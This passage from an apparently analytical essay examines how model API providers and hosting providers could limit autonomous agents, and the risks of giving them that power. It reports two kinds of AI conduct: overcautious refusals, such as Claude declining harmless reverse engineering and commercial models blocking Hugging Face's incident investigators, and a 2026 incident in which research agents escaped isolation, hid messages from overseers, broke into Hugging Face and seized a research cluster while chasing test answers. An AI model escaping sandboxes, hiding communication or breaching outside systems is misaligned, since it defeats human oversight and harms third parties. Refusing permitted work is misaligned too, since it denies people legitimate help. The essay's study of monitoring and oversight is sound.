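OpenAI has no comparable control over resellers that never apply for approval. Zhang and colleagues note that the market grew even though the official terms already prohibited reselling API keys. But the market is unstable. Four of the 17 services they found had closed by the time they finished the paper.

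A stolen key is easier to deal with once someone discovers the theft, because the company that issued the key can cancel it. For a key to Claude on Bedrock, that company is AWS, not Anthropic. The victim has a strong reason to report the theft, since they are billed for the thief's usage.

The owner or the host has to act to secure an exposed server. Clark explains that an owner who looked would see a busy machine and an open connection, but not what the visitor was doing. A hosting provider can check from outside whether a rented server answers requests from strangers, without reading anyone's data, even though it can't easily tell which of its customers run agents. It could then warn the customer and disconnect the server if nothing changed. This would not help with servers in homes and offices, which have no hosting provider.

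### How much leakage is too much?

How much a leak matters depends on whom the restriction is meant to stop. Suppose an eight-hour limit would affect 10,000 unattended agents, and 500 of them keep running through resellers or stolen keys. If the purpose is to reduce accidents by careless operators, the limit does well, because it still works on 95% of the agents. But suppose the purpose is to prevent serious attacks, and 100 of the 10,000 agents belong to people planning them. Those people have the strongest reason to look for another route, so all 100 of their agents could be among the 500, and the limit would then stop none of them.

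Leaks matter less when a legal substitute is nearly as good. An operator who wants to avoid a limit on Fable 5.2 can buy K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind on general tests, from a seller that does not apply the limit. Unofficial access to Fable gives the operator those three months of capability, but with the risk of receiving a different model or losing data. Using an exposed server usually only saves money. An ordinary time limit on agents could therefore probably still work with a leak of several percent.

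Models reserved for vetted customers need much tighter control. Restricting access to Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber is useful only while attackers don't have an equivalent, and one stolen key could give a capable group what it needs. Requiring approved network addresses, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, makes sense for these models, even though this would be too burdensome for millions of ordinary customers.

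A strict restriction could also push operators toward unofficial resellers, just as it could push them toward open-weight models. At the prices above, an unofficial reseller saves an operator roughly $10 to $13 on the 200-turn job. If using the reseller also avoided $15 worth of human approvals, the saving would rise to about $25 to $28. Some operators who now avoid resellers because of the risks might then use them.

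## What are the dangers of giving model API providers this power?

A model API provider that can stop dangerous agents can also stop a competitor's agent, or a harmless one by mistake. It may set weak limits because long runs earn it money, and its rules for customers don't cover agents run by its own staff. A government could also order it to cut people off for reasons unrelated to safety. In some respects, this power would be safer with hosting providers, largely because there are many of them and they know little about their customers' agents.

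### Policing competitors

Anthropic sells Claude to companies that make coding agents, and it also competes with them by selling Claude Code. The Brookings Institution commentary *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) calls this kind of conflict "an invitation to abuse". It notes that nine out of ten companies in the summer 2025 class of the startup program Y Combinator had built their products around AI, and nearly all depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

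The main example is Windsurf, a popular coding agent. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was moving toward a competitor.

Anthropic gave a commercial reason and didn't need an autonomy restriction to act on it. But a restriction would make it easier to justify treating competitors differently, even in good faith. Anthropic can record approvals in Managed Agents, where it runs the whole loop, but it can't verify them in another company's scaffold, so it could reasonably require phone confirmations only for other companies' agents. At the prices used earlier, the three confirmations in the 200-turn job cost about $15 of a person's time. The job would then cost a customer about $29 with a competitor's agent and $14 with Anthropic's.

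Customers already face a similar disadvantage in cybersecurity. Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable for some cybersecurity tasks, according to 龙's August 2026 article *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, which summarizes reporting by The Information. Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to weaken models in the same way when they use them in their own products. Customers such as the legal software company Harvey and the coding company Cursor have started training their own models to prepare for worse treatment.

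Ramzanali and Wheeler want the law to forbid model companies from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality, as it once did with railroads and telegraph companies. Under their proposal, model companies could not cut off a customer for competing with them or use the customer's data to copy its product. Such a law would probably have protected Windsurf. It would have been harder to apply if Anthropic had cited safety, because a regulator would have had to decide whether that reason was genuine. A single public limit that also covered the provider's own agents would make pretexts harder to use.

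If a hosting provider had cut off Windsurf instead, Windsurf could have rented servers elsewhere. But the largest hosts have much the same conflict of interest, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell agents and have invested in model companies. A small company that only rents out servers doesn't have this conflict, because it doesn't sell an agent.

### Earning more from longer runs

API providers earn more when agents work longer, and a job's token bill grows faster than its number of turns. At Fable 5.2's prices, one 400-turn job costs up to $36, while two 200-turn jobs cost about $28. A rule that made operators start a new job halfway through would therefore cost Anthropic about $8 in sales, and one that led them to abandon the work would cost it up to $36.

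Anthropic's revenue reached about $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report that 龙 cites. The figure doesn't separate agents from other uses, but a company growing this fast has a reason to avoid limits that would reduce usage.

Providers have the opposite incentive when customers pay a flat monthly fee, because long runs then cost the provider money. Anthropic's attempt to restrict subscribers who used other companies' agent programs is consistent with this incentive. Without a legal standard, providers might set loose limits for API customers and tight ones for subscribers, even though paying by subscription doesn't make someone's agent more dangerous.

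Model companies have sometimes put safety ahead of speed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that the model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. By late August, OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

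These pauses delayed research and future products, but they didn't limit agents that customers were already paying to run. Competition also continued. *More agents go rogue* (Hof, 2026) describes a week in September when OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day. That week, a researcher linked a swarm of agents, at least two of them from OpenAI, to a break-in at a government agency. The releases suggest that a company would struggle to slow down alone, though they don't prove that either company's limits were weak. A legal limit on all providers would at least stop any one provider from winning customers by being more lenient.

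A hosting provider has less reason to resist a time limit, because it earns the same amount from a $6 server whether the agent on it works for an hour or a month. It has more reason to resist a limit on renting extra machines, because it earns money from each one, as Amazon did in the DN42 case.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Rules for customers would not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when the company was training several research models it didn't plan to release.

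The agents were mostly supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to get online and to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a crash of the store in early July didn't realize how significant it was. They rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and resumed testing. By July 8, the agents had created another message board.

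In the test, called ExploitGym, models must break into software and retrieve hidden answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some agents began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. On July 9, one took over an application on Modal, an AI cloud platform. Two days later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The attack did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the correct answers, but they had read about the test online and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's grader would also check how they got them.

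Hugging Face detected the break-in with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. On July 16, it reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had removed the intruder but didn't know which model was responsible. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they eventually gained full control of a research cluster. On July 19, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity, and the company began stopping the test runs. It made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

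Only OpenAI could have stopped the attack at its source, because it ran the models. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own machines, and Modal could have shut down the application they had taken over, but neither could stop the agents from trying elsewhere. If OpenAI was renting the computers, their owner could have switched them off, but it would first have had to notice something that OpenAI's own staff had largely missed.

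OpenAI had better protections for its customers' agents than for these agents. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, it said it had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In a test it built afterward, ChatGPT's standard instructions and scaffold could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors while investigating the incident.

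OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A legal restriction could require something similar by covering every agent loop that runs on a company's models, including loops its own researchers start.

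### Outsiders inside the companies

Someone would have to check that a model company obeyed such a rule. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as the model company's employees.

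Anthropic took a step in this direction in October 2026 by announcing employee-like access for a team from METR. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), also argued that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

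In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had redacted much less from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed agents inside those companies. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in that report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

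OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

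Critics consider those limits too tight. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had fired three safety employees, one of whom had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

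GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments that cover how companies monitor their internal agents and what those agents are allowed to do, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Assessors with that access could check whether a company's own agents followed the same limits as its customers' agents. They would be much less help to a customer with a complaint, because OpenAI's assessors examine its models and safeguards, not whether it suspended a customer unfairly.

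### Private data and blocked work

Enforcing an autonomy restriction through the API requires the provider to examine prompts, which may contain source code, medical records or legal advice. Zero data retention reduces the intrusion but makes mistakes harder to correct, because reviewers can't check a conversation the provider didn't keep.

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when violations are rare. Suppose a provider handles a million agent loops a day, and 1,000 of them break a rule against renting computers without approval. A classifier that catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other loops would stop 950 loops correctly and 9,990 by mistake. More than nine in ten of the loops it stopped would have been following the rule. A limit on tool calls would cause far fewer errors of this kind, because counting calls doesn't require judging what an agent is doing.

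In October 2026, users complained that Claude was refusing harmless reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its original code). According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*, many game developers said it would not work on their own projects. Some users blamed an instruction that allegedly tells the model not to recreate specific existing games. Such a rule would have a sensible purpose, since scammers have threatened to clone developers' demos into complete games before the originals come out. But the alleged text also permits games based on a user's own designs, so the model may have been misapplying it. We can't tell from the complaints how often this happened.

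Hugging Face's experience is better documented. When its staff tried to analyze the July attack with commercial models, the providers blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't tell investigators from attackers. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. This let them analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without sending any of the stolen credentials outside the company.

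Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access program. Advance approval can prevent such mistakes, but only for organizations that apply before they need it.

Hosting providers would intrude less on privacy, but their mistakes could do more damage, because wrongly suspending a server can take down a shop's website along with its agent.

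### Orders from governments

The directive on Fable 5 showed that the US government can order a model company to cut off foreigners. The government cited national security, but a future one might want to put pressure on a trading partner or punish a critic. It could use an autonomy restriction to limit one country's agents to short runs, which would attract less attention than cutting them off. The confirmation system would also create records of who was supervising which agents, and when.

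*Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) argues that governments already use private companies to do things they can't easily do themselves. American law enforcement avoided needing warrants by buying flight records from airlines, until public scrutiny ended the program. The Justice Department can also ask Apple to remove apps that the department dislikes. Boulos works for Imbue, a company that makes tools for user-controlled agents, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. His concern also applies to model access. An informal government request to a model provider can be harder to challenge than a formal order, because the customer may see only the provider's business decision.

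Customers abroad have even fewer options. A Brazilian company that lost Fable 5 in June could complain to Anthropic, but Anthropic could not lawfully restore access while the directive was in force. Brazilian regulators had no authority over the directive.

The June order did not depend on an autonomy restriction, so this danger would exist without one. A law that allowed restrictions only for stated purposes might make abuse easier to challenge.

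Hosting is less vulnerable to orders from any one government. The Brazilian company could rent a server from a local host, which answers to Brazilian courts, although it would still need an American model for the best results. A government would find it harder to abuse power that is spread among hundreds of hosts, but operators could also escape restrictions more easily.

### Agents under their users' control

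Some researchers would rather reduce people's dependence on these companies. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes agents that serve the company that controls them from "agent advocates", which act only for their users. An agent that shops, reads and writes for someone could learn as much about them as a close friend knows. A company that controlled the agent could steer the user toward its own products, and a user who switched to another agent would lose what the first one had learned about them.

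Kapoor and colleagues also worry about private companies governing what people do. The techniques that keep a model within safety limits can enforce any other rule a company chooses, whether or not the rule is legitimate, and they constrain ordinary users more than determined attackers. An autonomy restriction enforced through the API would have the same weakness, and the provider could later enforce other rules the same way.

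Agent advocates would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. To make this practical, Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and to capable models that the big platforms don't own. They also want open standards for safety and for connecting services, and regulation to keep platforms from shutting out competitors. They don't assume that hosts are neutral, noting that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hope to develop or influence the leading agents.

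A loyal agent is of little use if websites block it. Boulos says Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools. Boulos wants people to have a legal right to access their data and online services through software they choose.

The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this case, because a locally run model let the defenders keep working and protected their data. But an agent that is loyal to its user can still harm other people. If the DN42 agent had run entirely on its operator's hardware, it could still have tried to scan other people's machines, and no model company could have stopped it. Kapoor and colleagues mainly want to protect users from companies, but an autonomy restriction is partly meant to protect other people from users' agents.

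### Limits on the enforcer

A public body, instead of each provider, could set the restriction. For example, it could require confirmation after 50 tool calls for Claude Code and its competitors alike. This would make it harder for providers to favor their own products or relax the limit to increase sales. Publishing the limit would reveal little, since operators would discover it the first time an agent stopped.

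When a provider stops an agent, it should tell the customer which rule the agent broke and how to resume. Hidden restrictions, like the degraded answers Fable 5 gave at launch, would make an appeal almost impossible because the customer might not know that anything had happened.

Appeals would also need to be quick. OpenAI's temporary cybersecurity suspensions can last seven days, which is a long time for a business that depends on an agent. If a provider restricted an agent's autonomy, the customer could keep using the agent with a person approving each step until someone outside the provider decided the case.

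Outside auditors could look for patterns that individual customers can't see. If a provider stopped 2% of the loops in competitors' scaffolds but only 0.5% of similar loops in its own, it would have to explain the difference. Auditors could give a regulator the confidential evidence that was redacted from the public report.

Government requests would need separate rules. A law could require written orders with stated reasons, an end date and court review. Customers abroad would still have to rely on another country's courts, and they might need an explicit right to bring a case there.
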